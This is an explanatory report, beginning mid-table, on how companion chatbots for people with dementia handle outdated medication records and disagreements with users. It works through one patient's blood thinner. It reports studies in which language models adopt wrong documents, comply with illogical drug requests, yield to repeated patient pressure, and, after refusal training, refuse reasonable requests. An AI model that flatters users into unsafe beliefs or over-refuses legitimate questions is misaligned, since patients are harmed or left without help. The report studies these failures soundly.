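| Draft an answer | "Your list doesn't rule out ibuprofen. You can take one with food." | Agrees with the copy |
| Check the draft | Finds no conflict with the record or the interaction table | Passes |

Margaret takes ibuprofen with a blood thinner even though every step works as its developers intended. A benchmark that takes its correct answers from the record would mark the chatbot's answer as correct. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because the relevant fact isn't in its input.

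The rule that "no interaction found" must never become "yes" would block this draft. The companion might then answer, "I can't see a problem, but please check with Ruth." That is safer, but it leaves out the warning Margaret needs, and she may hear only the first half. The facts are in the discharge papers on her kitchen table and on the tablet box beside them. If she remembers the new tablets, she might mention them, and the companion would then have to weigh what she says against its list.

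### Keeping the list current

Researchers have tested cancellation messages and reconciliation (comparing all the sources on a person's medicines and agreeing on one list). None of the studies here tested dates, expiry rules or automatic refreshes in a companion chatbot, so the case for those is based on reasoning.

Showing the list's date is the simplest measure. "Your medicines list is from 28 September" would alert Ruth, who knows that her mother came home on the 30th, but Margaret may not make the connection. The date can also mislead, because a copy made this morning looks current even if nobody has updated the original since March. A companion should therefore store both the date it copied each entry and the date a person last confirmed it.

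Expiry rules use those dates automatically. They need to differ by type of entry, because a daily prescription and a painkiller in the bathroom cabinet go out of date in different ways. A reasonable set for Margaret might be:

| Entry | Treat as current until | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Daily prescription | The last packet should have run out | Ask Ruth or the pharmacy whether she still takes it |
| Paused prescription | The planned restart date | Ask whether she has restarted it |
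| Ruth's report of Advil in the house | Ruth reports that it has gone | Remove it, but don't assume there is no ibuprofen |
| Acetaminophen limit in the care plan | The next planned review, or any hospital stay | Ask a pharmacist before offering it |

A medication entry should remain valid for warnings longer than for permission. If Margaret's apixaban entry expires, the companion should stop telling her to keep taking it as usual, but should still warn her against ibuprofen until someone confirms that she has stopped the apixaban. Otherwise, the companion would treat the expired entry as missing and not give the warning.

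Expiring entries one at a time can't reveal a drug that was never on the list. To guard against missing drugs, the whole list has to expire at once, and a hospital stay is the obvious trigger. The companion would then not approve any new medicine until it had a new list that someone had confirmed. It has to learn about the stay from a hospital notice, from Ruth, or by asking when the house has been silent for several days.

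Even a medication list fetched straight after discharge may be wrong. Al Musawi and colleagues had a pharmacist build a correct list for each of seven hospital patients and found 24 discrepancies in the hospital's record. The doctors agreed that all 24 were errors but corrected only ten in the discharge summary, mainly because the pharmacist had raised them too close to the patient's departure. Seven patients are too few to estimate an error rate. The pharmacist also interviewed the patients two weeks later, which would be a sensible time for a companion to request a second update.

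Comparing sources catches errors that a single source would miss. In the geriatric ward study, the structured interview with the patient or caregiver led to 58 changes or additions to the medication list, and a call to the community pharmacist led to another 64, more than half the total. But for ten of the 52 patients, the hospital had no community pharmacy to call.

A companion that compared sources automatically would also need a rule for which differences matter. The Dutch figures suggest that most older people on several medicines have at least one mismatch, so a companion that refused to answer whenever two lists differed would be nearly useless. For a question about ibuprofen, it could give the warning if any source lists a blood thinner. That would sometimes keep Margaret from taking a painkiller she could safely use. It would still miss a drug that is absent from every source. In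 the Netherlands, one in 14 medicines was missing from both professional lists.

Pharmacists are good at finding discrepancies, but the evidence that finding them improves health is weaker. Pfister and colleagues' patients came from a randomised trial in which adding pharmacists to the ward team did not reduce drug-related readmissions over 180 days. Some later subgroup analyses favoured the pharmacists, but examining enough subgroups will often produce a favourable result by chance. The pharmacists also reviewed treatment and joined ward rounds, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of a correct list.

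A reconciled medication list starts to go out of date the next day, so Bosch-Lenders and colleagues recommend checking it whenever someone on several medicines visits the GP or pharmacy. They also suggest "brown-bag" reviews, in which the patient brings every medicine in the house. This could work well for Margaret, because Ruth could read the labels to a pharmacist without relying on her mother's memory. The pharmacist would still have to ask which medicines Margaret uses, since the bag may contain tablets that her doctor stopped months ago. Ruth may not know, and a systematic review that Bosch-Lenders and colleagues cite links relying on a relative instead of the patient with more discrepancies.

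## Experiments in which the user and the record disagree

The companion tells Margaret not to take ibuprofen because she takes a blood thinner. "But my doctor took me off the blood thinner," she replies. Her record still lists an active prescription for apixaban, which the pharmacy filled on 20 September. Medication lists are wrong often enough that she may be right. But she also has dementia, so she may be thinking of a different drug or a different year.

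How much weight her word deserves depends on what she is disputing.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose Margaret answers a reminder with "I already took it." Neither her medication list nor a log of her earlier answers can confirm it. Her answer at five past eight is probably better evidence about the eight o'clock tablet than her answer at noon, and an empty Monday morning compartment in her pill organizer is better than either. Counting tablets is of limited help. If she opened the packet of 60 on the morning of 21 September and took two a day, 32 would remain before her morning dose on 5 October and 31 after it, but a single tablet missed in those two weeks would make the count misleading. If the companion wrongly accepts her answer, she misses a dose, while wrongly rejecting it may lead her to take two. Either can do harm if the drug is a blood thinner.

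"The doctor stopped it" is often plausible, because stopped drugs can stay on a list. One reason is that outpatient notes often record that a doctor stopped or paused a drug when the structured medication history doesn't (*Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History*, 2026). Margaret's claim is more likely to be true if she saw a doctor last week than if her last appointment was in February. The claim may also be true of a different drug. Someone who switched from warfarin to apixaban can correctly say that her doctor took her off "the blood thinner". The prescriber's notes or a letter from the clinic could show whether the doctor stopped the drug. The pharmacy's record might not, since a cancellation doesn't always reach the pharmacy.

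If Margaret says she takes something that isn't on her medication list, she is probably right, since records often miss over-the-counter drugs. Ignoring her would also do more harm than believing her. If the companion believes her about an Advil she last took in 2019, it gives one unnecessary warning, but if it ignores an Advil she took this morning, it may miss a dangerous combination. Ruth can check the bathroom cabinet.

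"I don't have that illness" is the only statement on which the record is usually a better source than the user, at least when several doctors have worked from the diagnosis. *Meeting the challenges in conducting research in vulnerable older adults with self-neglect* describes participants who denied having a medical condition but confirmed it after a medical review. The research team thought they might not have remembered all their conditions when asked. Margaret may also know an illness by another name, such as "my flutter" for atrial fibrillation. Deleting a real diagnosis would remove every warning that depends on it, while keeping a false one usually leads to some needless caution. The companion can keep the warnings until her next appointment, when her doctor can correct the diagnosis.

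### How well people report their own medicines

*Is it possible to diagnose therapeutic adherence in mild cognitive impairment* (Barnestein-Fonseca, Guerrero-Pertiñez and colleagues, 2024) compared what people said about taking their medicines with how many pills they had left. The 387 participants in Málaga, Spain, had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, were 73 on average and managed their own medicines. The researchers counted pills for up to two drugs per person and defined good adherence as taking 80% to 110% of the prescribed number. They also asked four questions, such as whether the person ever forgets to take their medication.

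At the first visit, pill counts identified 67 people who were not taking their medicines as prescribed. The four questions identified 39 of them, and the other 28 gave answers that suggested no problem. The questions also wrongly flagged 13% to 32% of people with good pill counts, depending on the visit. A second questionnaire, about the person's understanding of their illness, identified 42 of the 67. Across the visits, agreement beyond chance (kappa) between the questionnaires and pill counts was only 0.16 to 0.35.

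Barnestein-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that such questionnaires are suitable for clinical practice. But the study's results are too weak for a companion that has to decide about a single tablet, and they don't concern single tablets. A person who misses Monday's dose and takes two on Tuesday still has a perfect pill count. The study didn't check whether participants who said they had taken a dose that morning had actually taken it.

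Naming one's medicines is a separate skill, and the evidence on it comes from broader groups. Schönenberg and Prell (2021), in *Factors Influencing Self-Reported Medication Use*, analysed a European survey of 77,261 people with an average age of 68. Memory, depression and the number of medicines taken all influenced what people reported, but how much varied with the illness.

How often people report the drugs in their records also depends on the type of drug. In Finland in 1999, researchers compared women's answers to a postal survey with the national prescription register. According to *The relationship between self-reported and registry-based data on use of psychoactive medications*, 83% of the women with diuretics (water tablets) in their register entries reported them. Only 44% of the 1,638 women with antidepressants or other psychoactive drugs in their entries reported those. Some may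 have stopped taking them or used them only occasionally, and others may not have wanted to say. The women were in their late fifties and sixties, and the researchers did not select them for memory problems.

A companion can therefore rely more on what Margaret says she takes than on what she leaves out. If she lists her medicines and omits apixaban, she hasn't said that she stopped taking it.

### What models do with a wrong text

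Early experiments on conflicting information gave a language model a document that contradicted what it had learned in training. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions in six subjects, including 249 about drug doses from a medical reference work. They asked each question without a document, then again with a document in which they had altered the answer. For doses, they multiplied the correct number by ten factors between 0.1 and 10.

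When GPT-4o had answered correctly on its own and the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus, the best of the six models, did so 31.3% of the time. These rates cover all six subjects, not only doses. When the document was right and their own answers had been wrong, both models adopted the correct answer about 90% of the time.

The models rejected absurd errors more often than plausible ones. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference gives as 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It switched to 45 mg when a document gave that dose, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

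A companion might therefore notice a tenfold typing error in Margaret's apixaban dose, but an outdated entry looks the same as a current one. The model's training data also doesn't include whether her doctor stopped the drug, so the model has no information of its own to check the record against. The models in this experiment are more than two years old, but a newer one wouldn't have that information either.

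GPT-4 followed the document less often when told to use its own judgement than when told to keep strictly to the text. Developers of companion chatbots often choose the strict instruction to prevent hallucination, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat the record's mistakes.

### What models do when a user is wrong

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models with requests that contradicted their training, again without any patient record. They wrote requests that treated the brand and generic names of one drug as different drugs, for example by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

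GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B complied with 47, while Llama 3 70B refused 21. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and should first recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of 50 and gave the right reason.

A user could easily make the same mistake with ibuprofen by saying, "All right, I'll have an Advil instead." That sounds like a compromise, and a model may accept it even though Advil is ibuprofen and its training data linked the two names thousands of times. A companion chatbot can prevent this by matching drug names to codes before the model writes its reply.

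Chen and colleagues also trained two models on 300 illogical requests paired with suitable refusals. GPT-4o mini then refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, up from 12 before training. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 12. Twenty requests are too few for a reliable rate, but the results suggest that a model trained to refuse illogical requests may also refuse when the user is right.

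Users can also keep pressing an unsafe belief. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 five-turn conversations in which a patient tries to get the model to accept one. The patient first asks, then cites personal experience, friends and family, and outside evidence such as articles or videos, and finally demands agreement. A physician reviewed the safe answer for every case. The researchers ran the conversations on 20 models under four sets of instructions. Another language model judged the replies, counting any that supported the belief at all as unsafe, even if they included warnings.

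| Turn | What the patient does | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the question | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites outside evidence | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The drop in unsafe replies at the third turn isn't a recovery, because 46.3% of replies there were too vague to count as safe or unsafe. The models gave at least one unsafe reply in 82.1% of conversations about medication. GPT-5.4 Mini, the model that best resisted pressure, still gave one in about half of all its conversations. When the researchers shuffled the order of the pressure turns for six models, most of the models still gave way often.

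Margaret could apply all this pressure without meaning to. She might cite her own experience ("I've taken ibuprofen for years and never had any trouble") or mention that her neighbour takes it too. If she forgets the answer and asks again, the model receives much the same input as if she were arguing.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the test. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that models yielded in 6.99% of replies in longer conversations and 2.53% in single exchanges. Two models appear in both studies. GPT-OSS-120B yielded less than 1% of the time in *Why LLMs Give In*, but gave unsafe replies 34.9% of the time in Joy and Farhan's test. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rates in longer conversations were 9.45% and 65.4%. Because the two studies use different conversations and scoring, we can't use either to predict how often a companion would yield to Margaret. In both studies, longer conversations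 made yielding more likely.

In Joy and Farhan's tests, the patient is always wrong, so a model could score very well by ignoring everything the patient said after the first question. They tested an instruction to disregard the user's later comments, opinions and corrections, which cut unsafe replies from 58.0% to 43.9%. In a companion chatbot, the same instruction would also make the model disregard a user who correctly reports that her doctor has stopped a drug. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) varies how firmly a patient asserts a belief about a diagnosis, using five levels over several turns. For a companion, firmness is a poor guide to whether the user is right, because a person with dementia can be completely certain and mistaken.

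### Checking what users say against a health record

A study from the health technology company Verily is much closer to Margaret's case because it compares patients' statements with their health records. In *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary chatbot memory systems replace an old fact with the user's latest statement. Their system stores what the patient says separately from the FHIR record, which the conversation can't change. A language model condenses each message into a short note. A second step then compares the note with the record and labels it as agreement, a contradiction, a gap in the record, or medically irrelevant.

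The researchers mixed 432 real text-message sessions between 26 people and their health coaches with 243 invented sessions, each containing a conflict with an invented record. GPT-4o flagged a problem in 84.4% of the invented sessions when it was given accurate notes, and in 70.8% when it had to write the notes itself. The rate fell from 89.1% to 77.2% for conflicts involving prescriptions, and from 66.7% to 58.3% for those involving care plans.

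The scoring counted a flag even if the system cited the wrong part of the record. When the system wrote its own notes, it flagged a conflict and cited at least one of the right entries in 62.6% of sessions. The newer GPT-5.4 flagged fewer conflicts (73.3% with accurate notes and 56.4% with its own), apparently because it more often treated a statement as harmless.

In one session, a patient reports having stopped lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, because it seemed to cause dizziness. The system correctly flags a serious contradiction with the active prescription. In another, a patient wants a peanut butter bar and reports no major allergies, although the record lists a peanut allergy. The model's note mentions only "a snack, like a protein bar", so comparing the note with the record reveals no contradiction. A companion chatbot should therefore check both the user's own words and any summary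 of them against the medication list.

Pugh and colleagues measured only whether the system detected a conflict. The system didn't have to determine whether the patient or the record was right, or reply to the patient. The coaching participants were not a group with dementia.

In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what models do once they have the conflicting facts. They wrote 541 situations in which an assistant's stored information about a user supports no single answer, 227 of them because sources disagree. These range from insurance claims to medical matters. Other models scored the replies out of 20 for recognising the conflict, explaining it, showing suitable confidence, asking for what was missing and keeping to the stored facts. The best of the five models tested averaged below 15, and all five scored lowest on asking a useful question.

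Memory systems often lost the conflict when they stored information, before the model received it. Four systems that stored the same conversations kept between 46.2% and 91.7% of the conflicts intact. For a companion chatbot, the critical detail to keep is who said what, because "Apixaban stopped" without "according to Margaret" looks like a decision by her doctor.

### Four rules applied to Margaret's apixaban

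Margaret has said that her doctor took her off the blood thinner. The companion has to decide whether she can have ibuprofen now and what to tell her about tonight's apixaban.

| Rule | Ibuprofen now | Tonight's apixaban | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the record | No | Take it | Her doctor did stop it, perhaps because she was bleeding |
| Trust the user | No warning about a blood thinner | Skip it | She is mistaken, so she adds ibuprofen to apixaban and then loses her protection against clots |
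| Take the safer action | No | Undefined | The evening dose comes and the companion has no answer |
| Ask and hand over | Not until someone has checked | Whatever the prescriber confirms | Nobody answers before the dose is due |

A companion that always trusts the record gives Margaret the same answer every time she asks. The answer comes from a dated prescription that a clinician entered, and anyone can later find out why the companion gave it. But the companion also disregards Margaret's objection, even when it might reveal that the entry is out of date.

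Trusting the user is partly a matter of respect, since it is her body and her treatment, and she was in the room with the doctor. However, under this rule one confused sentence could make the chatbot treat a blood thinner as stopped, and another could reverse that ten minutes later. A stricter rule would require support before a user's statement could override the record. *CLEAR* (2026), a design for answering medical questions from several sources, sets similar conditions for newly retrieved evidence. The evidence must address the question directly, come from a credible source, clearly support the new conclusion and explain why the old one is less appropriate. Margaret's remark addresses the question but gives no reason for the change. A clinic letter that Ruth reads aloud, saying that the doctor stopped apixaban on 1 October because of a bleed, would meet all four conditions.

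Taking the safer action works well for the ibuprofen, because the only harm from waiting is a sore knee. It doesn't work for the apixaban itself, because continuing it can cause bleeding if her doctor has stopped it, and stopping it can cause a clot if she still needs it.

Asking and handing over is the only rule that can establish the truth, but the companion has to ask the right person. Margaret may not remember when the appointment was, Ruth may not have gone with her, and the pharmacy may not have heard about the change. The prescriber's office is the best source, but it closes in the evening. The companion also needs another rule for what to tell Margaret to do while she waits.

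Yang and colleagues also compared fixed rules with a policy that chooses an action for each conflict. A rule that always preferred one source gave a definite answer in all 227 source conflicts, although none of them had a definite answer. This result is weaker than it seems, because the researchers selected conflicts that no rule could resolve. The flexible policy can commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, wait, or try something reversible. The last option is mostly unavailable for medicines, because a swallowed tablet can't be taken back. The policy improved the responses of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o, but made little overall difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

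A workable combination would treat the two decisions separately. For a new medicine, the companion should give a warning if either source mentions a blood thinner. For a regular medicine, it should not treat Margaret's statement as cancelling the prescription. It should record the statement under her name, stop saying "keep taking your apixaban as usual", and contact the prescriber or Ruth before the next dose is due.

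### When a missed dose and a double dose can both harm

The same difficulty arises when Margaret can't tell whether she has already taken this morning's apixaban. Let $q$ be the probability that she has, $D$ the harm of a second tablet and $M$ the harm of a missed one. Telling her to take a tablet has an expected harm of $qD$, and telling her not to has an expected harm of $(1-q)M$. Taking one is therefore the safer action only if

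$$q<\frac{M}{M+D}$$

The companion should tell the user not to take a dose if the probability that she has already taken it is above a threshold. If a double dose and a missed dose are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. It drops to 25% if a double dose is three times as harmful, and rises to 75% if a missed dose is three times as harmful. If there is a 40% chance that she has taken it, the companion should tell her not to take one when a double dose is three times as harmful, and to take one in the other two cases.

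A companion doesn't have reliable values for any of these quantities. The self-report studies give no figure for $q$, and $M$ and $D$ depend on the drug, the user's kidney function, why she takes the drug and how soon the next dose is due. The apixaban label's advice on missed doses only helps people who know they missed one. The cautious-sounding rule "when in doubt, skip it" could leave a user who is in doubt every morning without her blood thinner for a week.

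Margaret's doctor or pharmacist could settle this in advance by adding a line to her care plan for each drug on what to do when nobody knows whether she has taken a dose. The companion would then follow a clinician's decision based on her history. A pill organizer that shows whether this morning's compartment is empty would help more than any rule, because it would bring $q$ much closer to 0 or 1.

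### Correcting her without distressing or deceiving her

None of these experiments tested how to word a correction for someone with dementia, so the case for any particular wording rests on reasoning.

If the companion said, "No, Margaret, you're wrong, you still take apixaban," it would be claiming more than it can know. This could also frighten or humiliate her, and she may remember the feeling after she has forgotten the reason. Saying "Yes, your doctor stopped it" would avoid an argument, but she might act on it. Agreeing with her aloud while quietly alerting Ruth would also deceive her, even if it kept her safe.

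The companion can avoid both by talking about its list instead of her memory:

"You may be right, Margaret. My list still has your blood thinner on it, but the list could be out of date. Please don't take ibuprofen until we've checked. Shall I ring Ruth now?"

She learns from this reply where the information comes from and about the call, and she doesn't have to admit a mistake. "You may be right" is honest only while there is doubt. If the clinic confirmed the prescription an hour ago, the companion should say, "The clinic told us this morning that you still take it."

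The instruction has to stay clear, however gentle the rest of the reply is. Many of the vague replies in Joy and Farhan's test came when the patient mentioned friends and family. A reply such as "everyone's different, so it's worth being careful" might leave Margaret free to open the packet. If she asks again, repeating a fixed sentence will be more reliable than having the model write a new answer after reading four rounds of objections. The companion should still check each message for new information, since her fifth reply may be the first to mention that she saw the doctor yesterday.

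Some disagreements need no correction. If Margaret says she doesn't have dementia while asking about her knee, the companion can answer her question about ibuprofen without correcting her, because the ibuprofen warning doesn't depend on the diagnosis. If she asks whether she has dementia, "no" would be a lie, and a blunt "yes" from a chatbot could be cruel when she is alone. It could reply, "That's an important question, and I'd like you to have someone with you when you talk about it. Shall we ring Ruth?" She may well guess the answer from that, so her family and doctor should decide with her beforehand how she wants to hear it.

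## Home trials and released products

Participants in the experiments on disagreement had no real tablets to take. Home trials include conditions those experiments lacked, such as a pillbox, a spouse in the next room and reminders that go off while everyone is out. But the trials are very small, and the most detailed one didn't use a language model.

### Twenty weeks of medication check-ins

*A Collaborative Approach to Support Medication Management in Older Adults* (Mathur, Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of MATCHA, a scripted program the researchers built for a Google smart speaker with a touch screen. Seven people with mild cognitive impairment, aged 63 to 85, took part with their care partners, who were six spouses and a daughter. In the trial, 38% of interactions arose from misunderstandings. The researchers asked each pair when they took their medicines and entered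 those times. The paper describes no link to a prescription, pharmacy record or care plan, so a doctor's change could reach the program only if somebody altered the settings.

At each set time, the speaker asked whether the person had taken their medication instead of telling them to take it. In an earlier design session, one participant described hearing a phone alarm, taking the medicine, and then learning from his wife that he had already taken it. MATCHA responded to "yes" with cheers and praise. After "no" it offered to ask again later, and after "I don't remember" it suggested checking the pillbox.

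Only five pairs took part for the full 20 weeks. Two others left after four weeks, one because five check-ins a day were tiresome and the other because of travel. In those four weeks, the speaker made 476 check-ins and the researchers logged 84 responses (18%). The researchers then shortened the cheering, added touch buttons and allowed more time to answer. Over the next 16 weeks, they logged 760 responses to 1,120 check-ins (68%). Part of the rise came from losing the two pairs, who rarely responded. Without them, the response rate in the first four weeks was 27%.

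Even 68% may overstate the share of check-ins that people answered, because the 760 may include questions they asked on their own. The later examples from the logs include some of these, such as whether a husband had taken his morning medicines.

After the first four weeks, participants rated MATCHA's usability at about 85 out of 100, although 82% of the check-ins had gone unanswered, leaving most doses unaccounted for. The five remaining pairs wanted to keep MATCHA and were still using it after about 55 weeks. But the researchers had chosen people who were already engaged with their smart speakers, and most participants came from well-off households.

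### What a "yes" was worth

The researchers did not independently measure whether participants took their tablets. One participant said that when the doctor asks whether he and his wife take their medicines regularly, they feel they have to say yes even if they don't. Cheering every "yes" could add to that pressure.

Some of the answers were also ambiguous. During the first phase, people often replied that they were taking the medicine now, so the researchers added this as a recognised answer. The speaker acknowledged it and ended the conversation, but a person can say "taking it now" and then put the tablet down to answer the door. A single question also covered all the medicines due at that hour, and one care partner noticed that her husband sometimes took one pill and left the other in the pillbox. If Margaret took her metoprolol but not her apixaban, she could truthfully say yes, and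 a companion would record both as taken.

Care partners could misread the system too. One was glad to get an evening alert on her phone because she thought it meant her husband had taken his medicines. But as Mathur and colleagues describe the second phase, phones received an alert whenever a check-in began, so the alert showed only that the speaker had asked the question, not that he had answered or taken anything. Ruth could easily make the same mistake, so a companion's alerts should distinguish "we asked", "she said yes" and "the compartment is empty".

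The paper concludes that check-ins may reduce accidental double doses. This is plausible because a question prompts someone to look in the pillbox. But the trial had no comparison group and no pill counts, so it can't show whether double doses became rarer. The researchers recommend using a pillbox with sensors to establish what people actually take.

### Answers the system could not remember

Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it*, went back to the logs and sorted the 324 failed interactions by cause. Some had more than one:

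| What went wrong | Failed interactions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier answers | 220 (68%) | A care partner asked whether her husband had taken his morning medicines, and the speaker couldn't help |
| No explanation | 139 (43%) | A man asked why the speaker was checking now, since he thought he had taken them |
| Wording | 126 (39%) | The speaker told a man who wanted a yes or no to try again |
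| Flow of conversation | 68 (21%) | A man went to ask his wife, and the speaker offered to set a reminder |

The 220 memory failures make up about a quarter of the trial's 844 interactions. In many of them, people asked the speaker for something they had told it a few hours earlier.

Participants also couldn't correct a wrong answer they had given about their medicines. A daughter asked the speaker to remind her about medicines after an hour every day, but it did so only that day. If a doctor had changed the time of a dose, the speaker would have gone back to the old schedule the next morning, and the family would have had to notice the error.

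When these exchanges failed, people rephrased their questions, pointed to the pillbox or asked someone else in the house. Care partners did much of this work, and one described the speaker as another thing she had to manage.

A language model would probably remove many of the failures of wording and flow. It wouldn't fix the memory failures by itself, because the speaker would still need a stored log of doses to retrieve from. Without that log, a fluent model could even be more dangerous than the old system's annoying "I don't know how to help with that," because it could invent a friendly "Yes, you took it at eight" and make someone miss a dose.

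Mathur and colleagues also argue that the system has to work out what the person wants to know, even if it stores everything. One care partner said she sometimes asks about the pillbox to check the morning's medicines and sometimes to see what remains for the evening. A companion that retrieves the right log but answers for the wrong half of the day would give wrong advice.

### Trials with newer systems

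The same research group is now testing Robin, a companion that runs on Amazon's Echo Dot speakers and does use a language model. Zubatiy and colleagues describe the work as early-stage. The participants are older adults living independently in apartments within an assisted living community, and the researchers no longer focus on people with mild cognitive impairment. Robin starts a conversation twice a day at times the participant chooses. It draws on the community's activity schedule and a profile of the person's hobbies and preferences, and it can give reminders. Zubatiy and colleagues do not mention a medication list or care plan among Robin's sources.

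In the group's earlier studies with ordinary Google speakers, researchers told participants not to reveal key personal details because Google might receive them. Robin's language model runs on the university's own protected system, so participants can tell it more. That system would also make it easier to add medication records later, but nobody has yet shown how well Robin would use them.

The early deployment shows how hard it is to measure success. Some conversations now last over five minutes and run to dozens of turns, but a participant who hears a useful reminder may not reply at all. If she doesn't, the log can't show whether she acted on the reminder or even heard it. This hardly matters for a chat about the weather, but after a reminder about apixaban, it leaves unclear whether she took the dose.

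*Remindful* (2026) tested reminders with people who have dementia, but in only two homes. A granddaughter used the system with her relative for four weeks, and a spouse used it for eight weeks with help from family living elsewhere. The reminders appeared on iPads around the home, and caregivers set them up and received alerts and summaries. The researchers recorded which reminders people acknowledged and asked the caregivers about trust, burden and usefulness. Two households can reveal problems that a laboratory would miss, such as where to put the iPads, but they are too few to estimate rates.

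*AI-Care* (2026) comes closer to the kind of grounding Margaret needs. It adds a conversational agent to an existing care platform for older adults with cognitive impairment, and bases safety-critical replies on records that a caregiver has verified. The designers limit it to coordination and reminders and exclude treatment decisions. They report how usable and acceptable people found it, but those ratings don't show whether the verified records were right. If the hospital changed a dose without telling Ruth, for example, she might confirm the old one in good faith.

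The source of a reminder also matters in commercial companions for older adults, such as the tabletop robot ElliQ. "Time for your tablet" sounds the same whether the robot has read a prescription or a relative has typed in "8 a.m., tablet". A typed reminder can help someone keep to a routine, but it wouldn't warn Margaret about ibuprofen or change when her doctor changes the dose. Buyers should therefore ask which record, if any, a companion reads, because they can't tell from the reminders alone.

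### ChatGPT and connected health records

Most assistants that connect to health records come from companies that serve the general public or from health providers. They include ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Amazon One Medical's Health AI and PatientGPT from Hartford HealthCare, a US hospital group. None is specifically a companion for people with dementia, but an older adult could use one that way. OpenAI documents ChatGPT's connection in some detail.

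ChatGPT Health began in early 2026 as a separate area for a limited group of users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* promised responses grounded in the user's own health information. But more than 70% of the early users' health conversations took place outside that area. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026), OpenAI therefore extended the feature to any conversation and began offering it to all adults in the United States. This suits Margaret, who would ask about ibuprofen in the middle of a chat about her garden.

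The details in the table come from two OpenAI help pages, *What is ChatGPT Health?* for the earlier version and *Health in ChatGPT* for the current one.

| Question | What OpenAI describes | Consequence for Margaret |
|---|---|---|
| What data enters? | Records from supported US hospital systems, One Medical and Function Health, data from Apple Health, and details the user adds | Her apixaban prescription could arrive automatically, but the Advil in the cabinet probably wouldn't |
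| How often does it refresh? | The first sync takes minutes or longer, and some accounts offer a "Sync now" button. The page gives no regular interval | She can't tell how long a change will take to arrive |
| Do answers cite entries? | The earlier version could cite records "when applicable". The current page describes browsing synced records but doesn't mention citations | Ruth may have to find the entry behind an answer herself |
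| Can a caregiver join? | The connection is for the user's own records | Ruth can't connect her mother's records to her own account as intended |

OpenAI recommends using a separate account, or a separate project with uploaded files, for another person's health information. Ruth could upload her mother's medication list to a project, but the file would not reflect later changes. The help page describes supervision of another person's account only for parents, who can turn the feature off for a linked teenager.

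Connecting a record also doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will use it, though it may do so when the data seem relevant and the user's settings allow it. If it doesn't, OpenAI suggests adding "@Health" to the message to make this more likely. Few people would think to do this when asking about a sore knee, and Margaret couldn't tell that a generic answer had left out her apixaban. At launch, ChatGPT also asked for permission before using connected data, unless the user had chosen to always allow it. In September, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to allow "low-risk actions". Fewer prompts would make the feature easier for someone with dementia to use, but would also give them fewer signs that ChatGPT is reading their records.

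### Changing the list by talking to it

OpenAI acknowledges that connected information can be out of date, for example when a medicine stays on the list after the person has stopped taking it. It asks users to report changes and check important details against the original source. The advice is sensible for many users, but it relies on abilities that dementia impairs.

Users can update their medication list in ChatGPT on a settings page or in conversation. According to OpenAI, a user can say that they no longer take a drug and ask ChatGPT to update their current medications. ChatGPT then displays a confirmation. The change affects only the user's ChatGPT profile, not the records held by their doctor or hospital.

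This separation prevents a confused remark from altering Margaret's medical record. But if she says, "I'm no longer taking my blood thinner, update my list," her profile will no longer match her prescription. The help page doesn't explain which one ChatGPT follows in its next answer. An on-screen confirmation would help a user who misspoke, but not one who mistakenly believes her doctor stopped the drug. The page also doesn't mention notifying relatives, so Ruth might not find out about the change.

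Unlike MATCHA, the design keeps a change in the profile after the day the user reports it. This is an advantage when the user is right, but mistaken reports also stay in the profile.

Old information can also remain in conversations and memories. When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already quoted in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. Conversations can create memories, which ChatGPT may use later to personalise its replies. If Margaret said by mistake that she had stopped her apixaban, ChatGPT could use that remark months later.

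### What the companies' tests leave out

OpenAI reports that physicians tested the feature extensively with connected health data before its release. OpenAI also works with hundreds of physicians who write realistic cases and criteria for a good answer. All its GPT-5.6 models scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks. At launch, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, so two people with identical records could get answers from different models.

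The launch announcement gives no rate of wrong answers about medicines and no count of people harmed. A better score on difficult health questions is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT opens the record when it should, or how often the medication list in the record is correct.

An independent evaluation could easily miss the same problems. If researchers type "I am 81 and take apixaban" into the question, they test the model's medical knowledge but not the connection to the record, the delay, whether the chatbot opens the record, or the effect of outdated entries. Connecting an invented patient's record would test more of these steps. To find out how often the whole system gives bad advice, researchers would have to connect real people's records and compare the answers with what those people actually take.

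### Regulation of software that advises patients

In the United States, whether such software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it makes recommendations to health professionals who can review the reasons behind them. Under FDA guidance, advice to patients and caregivers falls outside this exemption, so a companion that tells Margaret not to take ibuprofen because of her apixaban doesn't qualify for it.

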